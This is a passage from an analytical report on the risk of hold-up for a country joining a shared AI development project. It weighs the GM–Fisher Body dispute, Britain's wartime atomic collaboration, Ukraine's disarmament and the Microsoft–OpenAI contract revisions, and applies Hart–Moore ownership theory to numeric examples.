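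B should therefore work with a range for a. If a is 60 after the handover, B should join even if hold-up is certain, since it would still get 22.5. If a is 90, B should join only if it believes the chance of hold-up is below 0.62. When the plausible range is that wide, B will usually learn more by finding out what the host could run without it than by refining any other number.

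## Weigh the evidence from firms and experiments

Whether party B should join depends partly on p, the probability that party A will later reopen the terms. There is no series of past AI agreements from which to estimate p. Most of the evidence on hold-up comes from firms that depend on each other, and economists have argued about one case, General Motors and Fisher Body, since 1978.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

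In 1919, American carmakers were beginning to move from open cars to closed ones. Fisher Body, the industry's largest body builder, supplied both Ford and General Motors (GM). That year GM paid $27.6 million for 60% of Fisher Body's shares, and the two companies signed a ten-year supply contract. GM would buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher Body couldn't charge GM more than it charged others for similar bodies, but it could still supply other carmakers.

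In their 1978 paper, Klein and colleagues explained the contract as a defence against hold-up in both directions. Fisher Body had to invest in plant to serve GM, and the exclusive clause stopped GM from then threatening to buy elsewhere. The price formula stopped Fisher Body from exploiting a customer that could no longer leave. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either side expected. On this account, Fisher Body refused to put its plants next to GM's, and by 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable. GM bought the remaining 40% of Fisher Body's shares in 1926. Klein's later papers added that Fisher Body used too much labour because the formula made waste profitable. $100 of unnecessary wages would have cost GM $117.60 and left Fisher Body $17.60 better off.

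The story became the standard example of hold-up, but three papers published in April 2000 rejected it. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, checked where the plants stood and found that those opened from 1922 onwards were nearly all close to GM's factories. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, a reply in the same issue, complained that the list was incomplete. But his own fuller list has 12 of the 14 plants added between 1919 and 1924 near GM production. The claim about wasteful methods did no better. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, a review of the whole dispute, finds no evidence for it and some evidence that Fisher Body was notably efficient. (Brooks had been Coase's research assistant, so he isn't a neutral reviewer.)

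The other two papers looked at the wider relationship between GM and Fisher Body. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, describe it as one of trust. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues that GM bought the rest of Fisher Body mainly because it feared losing the Fisher brothers, and because the two firms had trouble financing new plants.

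Coase also thought it ludicrous that the brothers would have harmed GM while sitting on its most senior committees. Klein replies that they owned about 20% of Fisher Body and less than 2% of GM, so a dollar moved from GM to Fisher Body gained them about 20 cents and cost them less than 2 cents. This shows that they had a motive, but not that they acted on it.

### The dispute over Flint

In his reply, Klein gave up most of the original timing and now argued that the contract had worked well until 1924 and broke down in 1925, when GM's needs suddenly grew. GM made 587,341 vehicles in 1924 and 1,234,850 in 1926, while the share of closed cars in the industry's sales rose from 43% to 72%. Klein estimates that Fisher Body's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in those two years.

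GM wanted a large new body plant at Flint, Michigan, beside its Buick factory. The brothers preferred to expand in Detroit, 57 miles away, where they also made bodies for Chrysler. The contract did not specify where new plants should go or who should pay for them. While the two sides argued, GM paid the cost of moving the bodies to Flint plus 17.6%, and a shortage of bodies forced it to cut its production plans.

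Fisher Body had a good reason to hesitate. The contract had only about four years left, and a plant at Flint would have been of little use to any other carmaker, so GM could have held up Fisher Body when the contract expired. Klein accepts this, but objects that the brothers used GM's obligation to keep buying from them as leverage for a large payment, instead of simply asking for a longer contract. In his view they got the payment when GM bought them out. They received about $65 million in GM shares for a holding whose net assets were worth $28.6 million. But the gap is weak evidence of hold-up, because profitable companies often sell for more than their net assets.

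Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time of the purchase, later testified that buying the remaining shares was "a must". He said this in an antitrust case in the early 1950s, more than 25 years after the events. Klein takes the testimony as proof that the contract had failed. Coase reads it as describing a disagreement over which company should put up the capital, and later called the episode a normal business dispute.

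By 2009, Klein had moved the first hold-up back to 1922, into the period when he had previously said the contract was working. GM had asked for smaller body plants next to its Chevrolet factories, and Fisher Body resisted until GM took on half of the extra investment. The price formula stayed the same, which would have raised Fisher Body's return on its own capital. For example, if Fisher Body had variable costs of $100 a year and capital of $100, the 17.6% markup on variable costs would bring in $17.60 towards overheads and profit, or 17.6% of its capital. If GM supplied half the capital, Fisher Body would collect the same $17.60 on $50 of its own money, or 35.2%.

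That calculation leaves out rent. Brooks cites minutes from July 1922 in which the two companies agreed that GM should own the plants and lease them to Fisher Body. If the rent covered GM's full cost, Fisher Body gained little. Brooks adds that nothing in the contract obliged Fisher Body to pay for plants that neither side had foreseen, so splitting the cost of six plants equally looks like an ordinary compromise. He also wonders whether any fact could persuade Klein that no hold-up occurred. That seems fair, since Klein has changed his account of when and how the hold-up happened but still concludes that it did.

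The evidence still shows that a contract with a gap in it led to at least two serious disputes, in 1922 and 1925, and that GM bore real costs during the second. Whether either was a hold-up depends largely on the definition. For Klein, a hold-up occurs when one side exploits a gap in the contract at the other's expense, even without deceit. Flint probably qualifies on that definition, though not on Coase's, which treats opportunism as something close to fraud.

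Klein's definition is more useful to a joining party, because a partner with reasonable interests of its own can do as much damage as a dishonest one. Suppose a host wants to move the joint project's computing to a site that suits its own agencies, and the move would cut the joining party's access for a year. Even if the host has good engineering reasons, the joining party would have to pay for a different plan or accept the loss.

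### When protecting one side exposes the other

In 1919 the obvious danger was that GM would abandon Fisher Body after it had invested. The exclusive clause dealt with that danger and, if Klein is right, created the opposite one by tying GM to a single supplier for ten years. An AI agreement could easily contain a similar clause. The host might ask the joining party to use only the joint model, so that the project can count on that party's money and users. This would protect the host's investment but remove the joining party's second supplier. The joining party's advisers should examine the clauses that protect the host as closely as those that protect their own side.

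GM was less trapped than the standard story suggests. Brooks points out that it could order bodies elsewhere if Fisher Body could not fill its orders, and could buy or build its own body plants if the shortfall was serious. GM completed its merger with Fisher Body on 30 June 1926, bought an existing car factory in Flint, and had it producing bodies by November. That took about five months, compared with five years in the running example, though GM had Fisher Body's staff by then and would probably have needed longer without them. If GM still thought it had to buy its supplier, a party with a much longer rebuild time should expect to concede more.

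A standard commercial remedy for this kind of exposure is for the customer to pay for the equipment that only it needs. Coase heard about this remedy from businessmen in 1932 and concluded that specific assets seldom force firms to merge. His main example is A. O. Smith, which made car frames in a highly automated plant, much of which was specific to GM's cars. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. GM also owned the tools and dies that Fisher Body used for GM's cars, as Klein acknowledges.

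The remedy works for only some of what a joining party commits. If the party must rewrite its software for the joint model, the partners can pay for the work. But they can't take ownership of the capability it lets lapse, because that capability isn't a piece of equipment they can buy.

A firm that buys its partner still depends on the partner's people. In 1933 and 1934, when the Fishers were GM employees, they threatened to leave together unless GM gave them options on 200,000 shares. GM granted options on half that many. Freeland considers this the only real hold-up in GM's history with the Fishers and concludes that the merger made GM more vulnerable. Klein replies that the options were worth only about $1 million and that the episode was no more a hold-up than the dispute over Flint.

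Klein had argued earlier that a merger protects the buyer because a large workforce can't easily organise a joint threat to leave, but six brothers could. By the same reasoning, a host that takes over another party's research team may depend on a few people who trust one another and could resign together. This gives the joining party some leverage, but only while those people would still act on its behalf. After ten years in the host's country, they might instead threaten to leave to get better pay for themselves.

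### How far the evidence generalises

One disputed case can't show how often hold-up happens. Much broader evidence supports a related claim, that firms are more likely to merge when they have made larger relationship-specific investments. Klein quotes the economist Michael Whinston, who called the confirmation of this claim "one of the great success stories in industrial organization". Hart cites Paul Joskow's similar research on power plants built beside coal mines, and notes that the relationships between plants and mines can last for decades.

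This evidence fits the theory of Williamson and Klein better than that of Hart and Moore. Williamson and Klein predict that more specific investment leads to more integration. In Hart and Moore's theory, a merger protects the buyer's investment but weakens the incentives of the manager who loses control. The amount of specific investment therefore isn't enough to determine whether the firms should merge or which should own the other. That also depends on whose effort would suffer most, which researchers can rarely observe. However, Hart cites separate studies that support the narrower claim that ownership affects investments no contract can specify.

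The evidence therefore supports the general warning about dependence better than it supports any particular figure from a bargaining formula. Studies of mergers show that firms take dependence seriously enough to reorganise in response to it, but they don't measure how much a partner would take. The 22.5 that B stands to lose in the running example follows from assumptions about how two parties divide a gain.

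Observed disputes probably understate the risk of hold-up, because the most exposed parties take precautions. In Hart's example, a power plant locates halfway between several mines so that it doesn't depend on a single mine that could later demand more. Other firms merge at the start. The long contracts that remain are disproportionately those in which both sides expected to be reasonably safe. A low rate of hold-up among them would be weak evidence that a party can safely give up its fallback entirely.

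A hold-up can also succeed without leaving visible damage. By 1924 Fisher Body had plants beside the Chevrolet factories, as GM had asked. Coase's survey disproves the claim that Fisher Body put its plants in the wrong places, but it can't rule out that GM paid extra to get them in the right ones. Klein argues that two well-informed parties will usually settle before they waste much. In an AI agreement, hold-up might therefore appear as a quiet change to the cost-sharing rules, with no interruption in service.

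Another reason the theory may overstate the danger is that simple models assume a party takes whatever its bargaining position allows. Many businesses could exploit a partner and don't. Coase thought that concern for future business usually stops them. Klein doesn't deny this, but he holds that hold-ups occur when an unexpected change pushes a relationship outside its "self-enforcing range", the conditions under which reputation and contract terms together keep either side from exploiting the other.

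### Governments as the stronger party

Foreign investors have long faced a version of this problem, which Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". A government offers good terms to attract a foreign mining company, and its bargaining position improves once the company has sunk its money into a mine it can't move. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or take the mine over. A party that joins the agreement faces a similar risk because it can't easily move chips out of the host's data centre.

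The government's threat to take over the mine is weaker if it can't run the mine without the company, for example because it needs foreign engineers or spare parts. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the host's fallback accounted for two thirds of B's loss. A joining party's hardware is safest when the host can't make good use of it alone.

Carnegie's results on the World Trade Organization suggest that governments can accept limits on this kind of leverage, at least in trade.

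### Which restraints would hold when the stakes are very large

Party A gains 22.5 by reopening the terms in the running example, so it should keep to them only if it would lose more than that by breaking them. Suppose a good reputation is worth 5 a year to A because other countries keep making agreements with it, but each year A might get so far ahead in AI that it no longer needs partners. If the yearly chance of that is 10%, the reputation is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 50, and A keeps its word. If the chance is 25%, the total is only 20, and A does better by reopening the terms.

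The dividing line is 5/22.5, or about 22% a year. If A's fallback after the handover is 90 instead of 70, it gains 32.5 by reopening, and the line falls to about 15%. A host that was trustworthy when it signed could therefore become untrustworthy after a technical breakthrough, without any change in its character. The breakthrough might both raise its fallback and reduce its need for partners, and the two effects would add up. These figures illustrate the self-enforcing range and suggest that repeated dealing would restrain the host least when the joining party most needed it to.

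Reputation also works only if other countries can recognise a hold-up. Economists have had court testimony, company letters and board minutes on Fisher Body, and they still disagree about whether a hold-up occurred. Another of Klein's examples concerns a London flat rented out for a view of Edward VII's coronation procession, which the organisers cancelled when the king fell ill. Klein thought the owner had held up the tenant by refusing to move the booking to the new date, but Brooks notes that the court found no obvious agreement about what should happen in that event.

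A host that suspended access on security grounds would be even harder to judge, because much of the evidence would be secret. If only half of its potential partners concluded that it had acted badly, the host would lose 2.5 a year instead of 5. The dividing line in the example would then fall from 22% to 11%.

Fairness might restrain a host even when no outsider is monitoring it. In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz found that option contracts, which give one side the right but not the duty to trade on agreed terms, may reduce hold-up even when the parties can renegotiate. This may be because people use a contract as a reference point for what they are entitled to, as Hart and Moore suggested in 2008, so a demand that clearly departs from the written terms feels unfair. This is a reason to write down precise figures for access and computing even if no court will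 enforce them.

Relying on this effect between governments would be unwise. Laboratory volunteers give up little by being fair, but ministers who did the same with a decisive technology would have to justify it at home. A sense of fairness can also make a dispute harder to settle. In 1926 Sloan objected to a price for Fisher Body that reflected its profits from the existing contract, and Klein, writing in 2009, blamed GM's resistance to such a price for the long deadlock. GM kept shipping bodies to Flint in the meantime. A joining party that felt cheated might likewise refuse a bad offer that was still better than its fallback, and talks could collapse as a result.

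Personal ties also seem too weak to rely on. GM put Fred Fisher on its executive committee in 1922, partly to improve communication, and added two of his brothers in 1924. These ties didn't prevent the dispute over Flint a year later, though they may have helped to end it.

The host's own need for the joining party is the restraint most likely to last. By 1926 GM accounted for about 90% of Fisher Body's business, and the supply contract would expire in 1929. Fisher Body had real leverage over GM, but its directors knew it would end with the contract. They reminded shareholders that GM would then be free to make its own bodies or buy them elsewhere, and recommended selling.

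In the running example, A has no such worry, because it could get 70 without B. B shouldn't count on A's reputation to keep p below the limit of 0.70 to 0.89 unless B can find something that A would still need from it in five or ten years.

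## Weigh the record of parties that gave up a capability

Fisher Body built new plants for its partner but gave up very little that it already had. Three other parties did give up a capability, or the right to develop one, in return for a partner's promises. Britain merged its atomic bomb project into the American one in 1943. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia between 1992 and 1996. Microsoft agreed not to build the most advanced kind of AI itself while it relied on OpenAI. We can compare these cases by what the party gave up, what its partners promised, what happened to its outside option, who reopened the terms, and what it later recovered.

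### Britain loses its lead before it signs

In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of British scientists, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and should have the highest priority. Churchill and his chiefs of staff had agreed by September. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire the bomb. Roosevelt then suggested a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm.

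Some of them also worried about dependence. Shortly before the Maud report appeared, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, urged him not to press the Americans to do the work. Cherwell thought that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. However much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

Staying out went badly for Britain. A year after the Maud report, it had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge of Tube Alloys, the British project, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". After visiting the American laboratories, a senior project official predicted that the Americans would overtake Britain completely and then see no reason to let it join (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *British Nuclear Program*,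 2017).

Britain therefore lost most of its bargaining power before it had committed anything. In the running example's terms, b fell and a rose because the partner moved faster. A party that refuses to join for fear of hold-up should consider how long its present fallback will last, since it may have to join later on worse terms.

### The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park paper

Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in June 1942 to share information freely, but they didn't write the agreement down. Kimball (2007) notes in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* that the lack of a written record allowed the Americans running the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be. By February 1943 Churchill was complaining that the American War Department wanted to hear about British experiments but refused to describe its own. He came to Washington that May with studies of an independent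 British bomb, but the threat can't have been very convincing, because Britain couldn't build a pilot plant.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It barred each country from using the atomic bomb against a third country, or giving others information about it, without the other's consent. It also set up a Combined Policy Committee to supervise the work. British scientists moved to America, 19 of them to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Britain contributed uranium.

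The agreement had two gaps, and both favoured the host. Arneson quotes the text in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum he wrote as the State Department's adviser on atomic energy. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully, but exchange about large-scale plants would depend on ad hoc arrangements. All those plants were in the United States, and Britain would need to know about them if it ever built its own. The agreement also let the American president specify the terms for any post-war industrial advantages, which explicitly gave him the residual control rights over the peacetime benefits.

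A second document seemed to fix this. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On its face, this gave Britain a veto over ending the partnership. But according to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it, and he died the following April. Churchill knew he was relying on trust. He had written in May 1944 that later generations might judge him "too confiding", but that Britain could get no better terms and he did not fear being cheated.

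### How cooperation ended

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for help with them.

In April 1946 the American members of the Combined Policy Committee turned down a British proposal for continuing the cooperation. They argued that it would change the Quebec arrangements and that the UN Charter would therefore require it to be registered publicly, which might disturb talks on international control of atomic energy. Arneson records the telegrams that followed. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily stopped its work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it restart that work. Truman replied that "full and effective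 cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant designs for a plutonium plant.

Congress then passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. It made sharing restricted atomic data, whether civilian or military, punishable by death. In the American view, the act replaced all the wartime agreements.

### Did Congress act in ignorance?

One reading is that nobody exploited Britain, because Congress ended the cooperation without knowing that anyone had promised it. The facts support this, since members of Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 and could not have known about the Hyde Park paper. Kimball is more cautious and describes Congress and Truman as "either ignorant or dismissive" of the agreements.

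Ignorance can't explain the executive's actions, however. The American officials on the committee knew the Quebec terms when they refused the British request, about four months before the act became law. Truman had signed the November statement himself, and his reading of it is a good example of what Williamson calls retreating from the spirit of cooperation to the letter of the contract.

What happened after Congress found out also suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. If it had been, the discovery should have led to some repair. But two of the concessions were unwelcome in Washington: Britain could veto the use of the bomb, and it was receiving half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the administration consulted the congressional committee on atomic energy and reopened the negotiations. According to Arneson, it wanted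 to tidy up the wartime agreements, draw down the British uranium stockpile, restrict what Britain could store in future, and secure more ore from the Congo and South Africa, but restoring the lost cooperation was not among its aims.

The Americans had honest reasons for their position too. Canada's representative on the committee supported it in April 1946, which suggests that the point about the UN Charter wasn't just a pretext. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken that February. American officials also doubted that a country as exposed to attack as Britain was a safe place for plutonium plants.

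Congress most likely acted largely in ignorance of the promise, and the executive didn't. The difference matters less to the joining party than it seems, because Britain lost its access either way. B's estimate of p should include the chance that a legislature or a new leader who never saw the promise will override it.

### Was it hold-up?

The refusal of 1946 doesn't fit the usual hold-up pattern well, because the Americans kept what they had and didn't demand anything for restoring access. The negotiations of 1947, which produced the *modus vivendi* of January 1948, fit much better. Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, and with it the veto, and the United States got most of the available ore. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed, though Arneson admits that the Americans interpreted these areas more narrowly than the British wanted.

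Uranium was the one thing the United States still needed from Britain, and Britain gave it up for little in return. By the time Britain pressed for complete collaboration in 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test, the United States had already achieved its aims. It did consider a proposal to bring British scientists back to America. But in February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and then in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, and that ended the talks.

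Attlee's complaint probably overstated what Britain had sacrificed. Tube Alloys had stalled before the merger, so Britain's fallback was already close to 5, whereas B's falls from 20 to 5 in the running example. The merger may even have raised Britain's fallback, because its scientists came home knowing far more than when they left. Most of the imbalance came from the host's gains. By 1945 the United States had working factories, a tested design and a fallback that no longer required British help.

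### Rebuilding, and what Britain recovered

The Attlee government began contingency planning for plutonium in September 1945 and secretly decided to build a bomb in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. General Groves, who led the Manhattan Project during the war, had kept the British scientists in limited roles so that none of them saw the whole design. William Penney, who led the new project, therefore began by pooling everyone's notes in a single document. Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, more than five and a half years after the decision and more than seven years after the first American test.

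The United States tested a thermonuclear device a month later, so Britain was behind again. Britain decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb and tested one in November 1957. It took about 61 months to go from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear test, compared with about 88 for the United States. By that measure Britain moved roughly 1.4 times as fast, though two tests are a crude measure of speed. At that rate, a party that leaves after two years and needs 18 months to restore its old capability would take about ten years to regain its relative position, twice as long as in the running example.

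In 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act, Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, and the United States amended its law to permit the exchange of nuclear technology. It is hard to say how much Britain's own bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had suddenly made the United States want allies with something to offer, and Eisenhower had thought for years that the act was unreasonable. Britain's independent programme probably made it a more useful ally, but it was expensive for a country with a struggling economy. The agreement also brought back some of the dependence that the programme was meant to end, since later British weapons followed American designs and Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States.

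### Ukraine

Ukraine gave up an expensive and uncertain option to become a nuclear power. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left around 1,900 strategic warheads, a larger number of short-range ones, 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen heavy bombers in Ukraine. Ukraine had custody of the strategic weapons but could not fire them, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. It might have gained full control in time. It had missile factories and experienced engineers, but no plant for making or servicing warheads, so the ones it held would eventually have become unsafe or useless. It would also have faced pressure from Washington and Moscow.

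Ukraine sent its short-range weapons to Russia by May 1992, before it had secured payment for them. It bargained harder over the rest, and in January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. The United States would help pay for the dismantling, and Russia also wrote off part of Ukraine's energy debt. Russia and the United States largely kept these promises, and the last warheads left by June 1996.

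In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force against it, and not to use economic coercion to subordinate it to their own interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, to seek action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with such weapons, and to consult if questions arose about any of these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. The English title refers to "security assurances" because American negotiators would not offer the kind of guarantees that allies have. The memorandum contained no penalty for breaking it, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

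Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Both acts plainly breached its promise not to use force against Ukraine, which had no relevant gap. Russian officials have claimed that their only firm obligation concerned nuclear weapons, and that the 2014 change of government in Kyiv created a new state to which Russia owed nothing. Neither argument fits the text, because the promise covers all force and was made to the country rather than to a particular government.

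Russia took Ukrainian territory by force rather than using Ukraine's dependence on an agreement to obtain better terms within it. The closest thing to hold-up came in 2010, when Ukraine extended the lease on Russia's naval base in Crimea by 25 years in return for cheaper gas. But Russia's leverage came from Ukraine's need for gas, which would have existed even if Ukraine had kept the warheads.

The gaps in the memorandum mattered more for the other two signatories, Britain and the United States, which could correctly claim to have kept their word in 2014 without sending troops. Many Ukrainians had expected more. A joining party that accepts an assurance should ask what each signatory would have to do if someone broke it.

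Nobody can settle whether the weapons would have deterred Russia, because that depends on whether Ukraine could have made them usable and withstood the pressure in the meantime. The case is still relevant to the joining party because by 2014 Ukraine couldn't credibly threaten to restore what it had given up. The exchange of fuel and money for warheads worked, and both sides could check it as it went along. The promises that failed were open-ended and had to be kept after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

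### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In return it got exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, but accepted limits on its own research. The agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself and capped the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) also describes a contractual bar. The companies haven't published that contract, but their joint announcement of October 2025 listed as a change that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (OpenAI, 2025).

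Another term made the bar more dangerous for Microsoft. OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to later technology once OpenAI had achieved AGI, which it defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would then have lost access when a substitute was most valuable, after years of not being allowed to build one.

Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw the risk. In a 2022 email that came out during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire reports that he called the investment a "one-way door". According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, he said this because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams would be short of computing power.

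OpenAI depended on Microsoft as well. It trained and sold its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and wanted Microsoft's support for turning its business into a more conventional company. Investor.bg's *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI* reports that relations were once so bad that OpenAI considered asking antitrust regulators to break the contract. The two companies rewrote their agreement twice in six months.

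| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred, with a cap on model size (as reported) | Allowed, with size limits if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI | No new restriction announced |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, but at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
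| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | No longer relevant to the licence or the payments |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Mainly on Azure | Other clouds for some products | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Revenue sharing | Each pays the other | OpenAI's payments last until the panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

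Both sides gained something in October 2025. OpenAI got Microsoft's support for its restructuring and more freedom to choose where it bought computing. Microsoft got the right to build AGI, a longer licence, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud then prompted the second change. Microsoft feared that this would violate the contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. In a joint statement between the two deals, the companies said that the exclusive licence was unchanged and that their agreements had always contemplated collaborations like the one with Amazon. But Microsoft was privately considering legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The exclusive licence ended on 27 April 2026.

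Under the new terms, as Microsoft published them, OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty", meaning that the AGI clause was no longer a threat. But Microsoft also lost some of its access to OpenAI's research, which got less attention. The October terms gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. Six months later, in April, OpenAI said that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research, apart from what Microsoft needed to sell the products. Microsoft can still run the models, but it will learn less about how to make the next ones.

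This looks like hard bargaining between two parties that needed each other, and calling it hold-up in either direction would be a stretch. Microsoft did much better than Britain had in 1946 because it had kept more of its own capability. It owned the data centres and had gone on training smaller models. Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, described a strategy of staying three to six months behind the leaders.

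Even so, Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that his new team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes seven models that Microsoft presented in 2026, including a reasoning model trained without OpenAI's help. Microsoft has shown that it can restart, but not yet that it has caught up. If one of the world's richest companies needs a year or two with its chips, staff and customers in place, five years is a reasonable guess for a party that has given up all three.

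Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would lose a lot if OpenAI took that business elsewhere, a dependence it didn't have in 2019.

### What three cases can show about frequency

In all three cases somebody broke or reopened the terms, but we can infer very little from this about how often that happens. These cases are well known because something went wrong or because the stakes were high. Even in a random sample, three out of three would be weak evidence. If the true rate were 37%, three in a row would still come up about one time in twenty, and at 70%, about a third of the time. B's limit on p is somewhere between 0.70 and 0.89, and three cases are too few to show which side of it the true rate lies on.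 Adding Iran's stake in the European enrichment company Eurodif, or Britain's in the Galileo satellite system, would make the list longer but no more representative.

Belarus and Kazakhstan are a fairer comparison group for Ukraine. They gave up Soviet warheads at about the same time and received nearly identical assurances from the same three governments on the same day. Russia has invaded neither of them. One in three isn't necessarily the right estimate for p, because Belarus has stayed close to Moscow and may never have tested the promise. But the different outcomes suggest that the wording of an assurance matters less than what the stronger party later wants from each country, which B can't observe when it signs.

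## Decide who controls the jointly built AI

Microsoft came out of its dispute with OpenAI better than Britain came out of the Manhattan Project, partly because Microsoft still owned the data centres. Before signing, a joining party should therefore settle who will control the jointly built assets. The standard theory of this question is Hart and Moore's, in which an owner's only right is to exclude others from the asset.

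### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

In their yacht example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a new cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must split that value three ways with the skipper and the tycoon. His share of 80 wouldn't cover his cost, so he won't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper drops out of the bargaining because he is easy to replace. The chef and the tycoon then split the value equally, and the chef's 120 covers his cost. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself.

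Suppose the skipper can add another 240 by spending 100 of his own to learn the history of the local islands. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have to bargain with two people and would expect only 80, so he would not invest. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each get 120 and both invest. The tycoon is therefore the best owner, although he invests nothing.

Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to divide gains among more than two parties. A party's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the total, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. When the skipper owns the yacht, nobody can produce anything until all three parties are present, so the last to arrive adds the whole 240. Each party is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 80.

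With two parties, this is the same as splitting the gain equally. After the handover in the running example, B adds 5 if it arrives first and 100 − 70 = 30 if it arrives second, which average to the 17.5 calculated earlier. The results of the yacht example don't require this exact formula, only that a party keeps less of a gain when it needs more people's agreement to get it.

### Who should own what

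If only one party makes an investment that no contract can specify, that party should own all the assets, because it then has the strongest incentive to invest. *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach* (Schmitz, 2019) describes one exception, in which a researcher has no money and nobody can observe their later effort. A company that owns the assets must promise the researcher a generous share of any success, which can encourage more early research than letting the researcher own them. This exception probably matters more for a small laboratory than for a government.

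An indispensable party should also own the assets. The chef has to reach an agreement with the tycoon anyway, so giving the yacht to someone else only adds another person to the bargaining.

Assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, the tycoon would have to settle with both before he gained anything from planning his parties, and he would keep a third of the benefit. If the chef owned both parts, the tycoon would have to settle only with the chef and would keep half. The skipper would lose nothing, because he would need the chef's agreement either way.

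No more than one party should hold a veto over an asset. If two parties each hold a veto, neither can use the asset without the other's permission. Giving one of them sole control strengthens that party's incentive to invest and leaves the other's unchanged, since the other needed permission before and still does. Where a project needs most of a group but no particular member, Hart and Moore recommend a simple majority vote within the group. They compare this to oil pipelines that several refineries own together, with shares that reflect each refinery's use.

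In the running example, an extra veto can leave B worse off. Suppose a neutral country, C, contributes nothing but must approve if A and B are to continue the project after the handover. The gain of 25 from staying together is then split three ways, so B gets 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 instead of 17.5. C's veto can still help B if it also stops A from using the joint assets alone. If that holds A's fallback at 40, the gain to share is 55, and B gets 5 + 18.3 = 23.3. But if A and C together can use the assets without B, B again gets 13.3, and C gets 23.3 for its help. B should therefore accept a neutral guardian only if the host can't buy its cooperation.

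### When shared control works better

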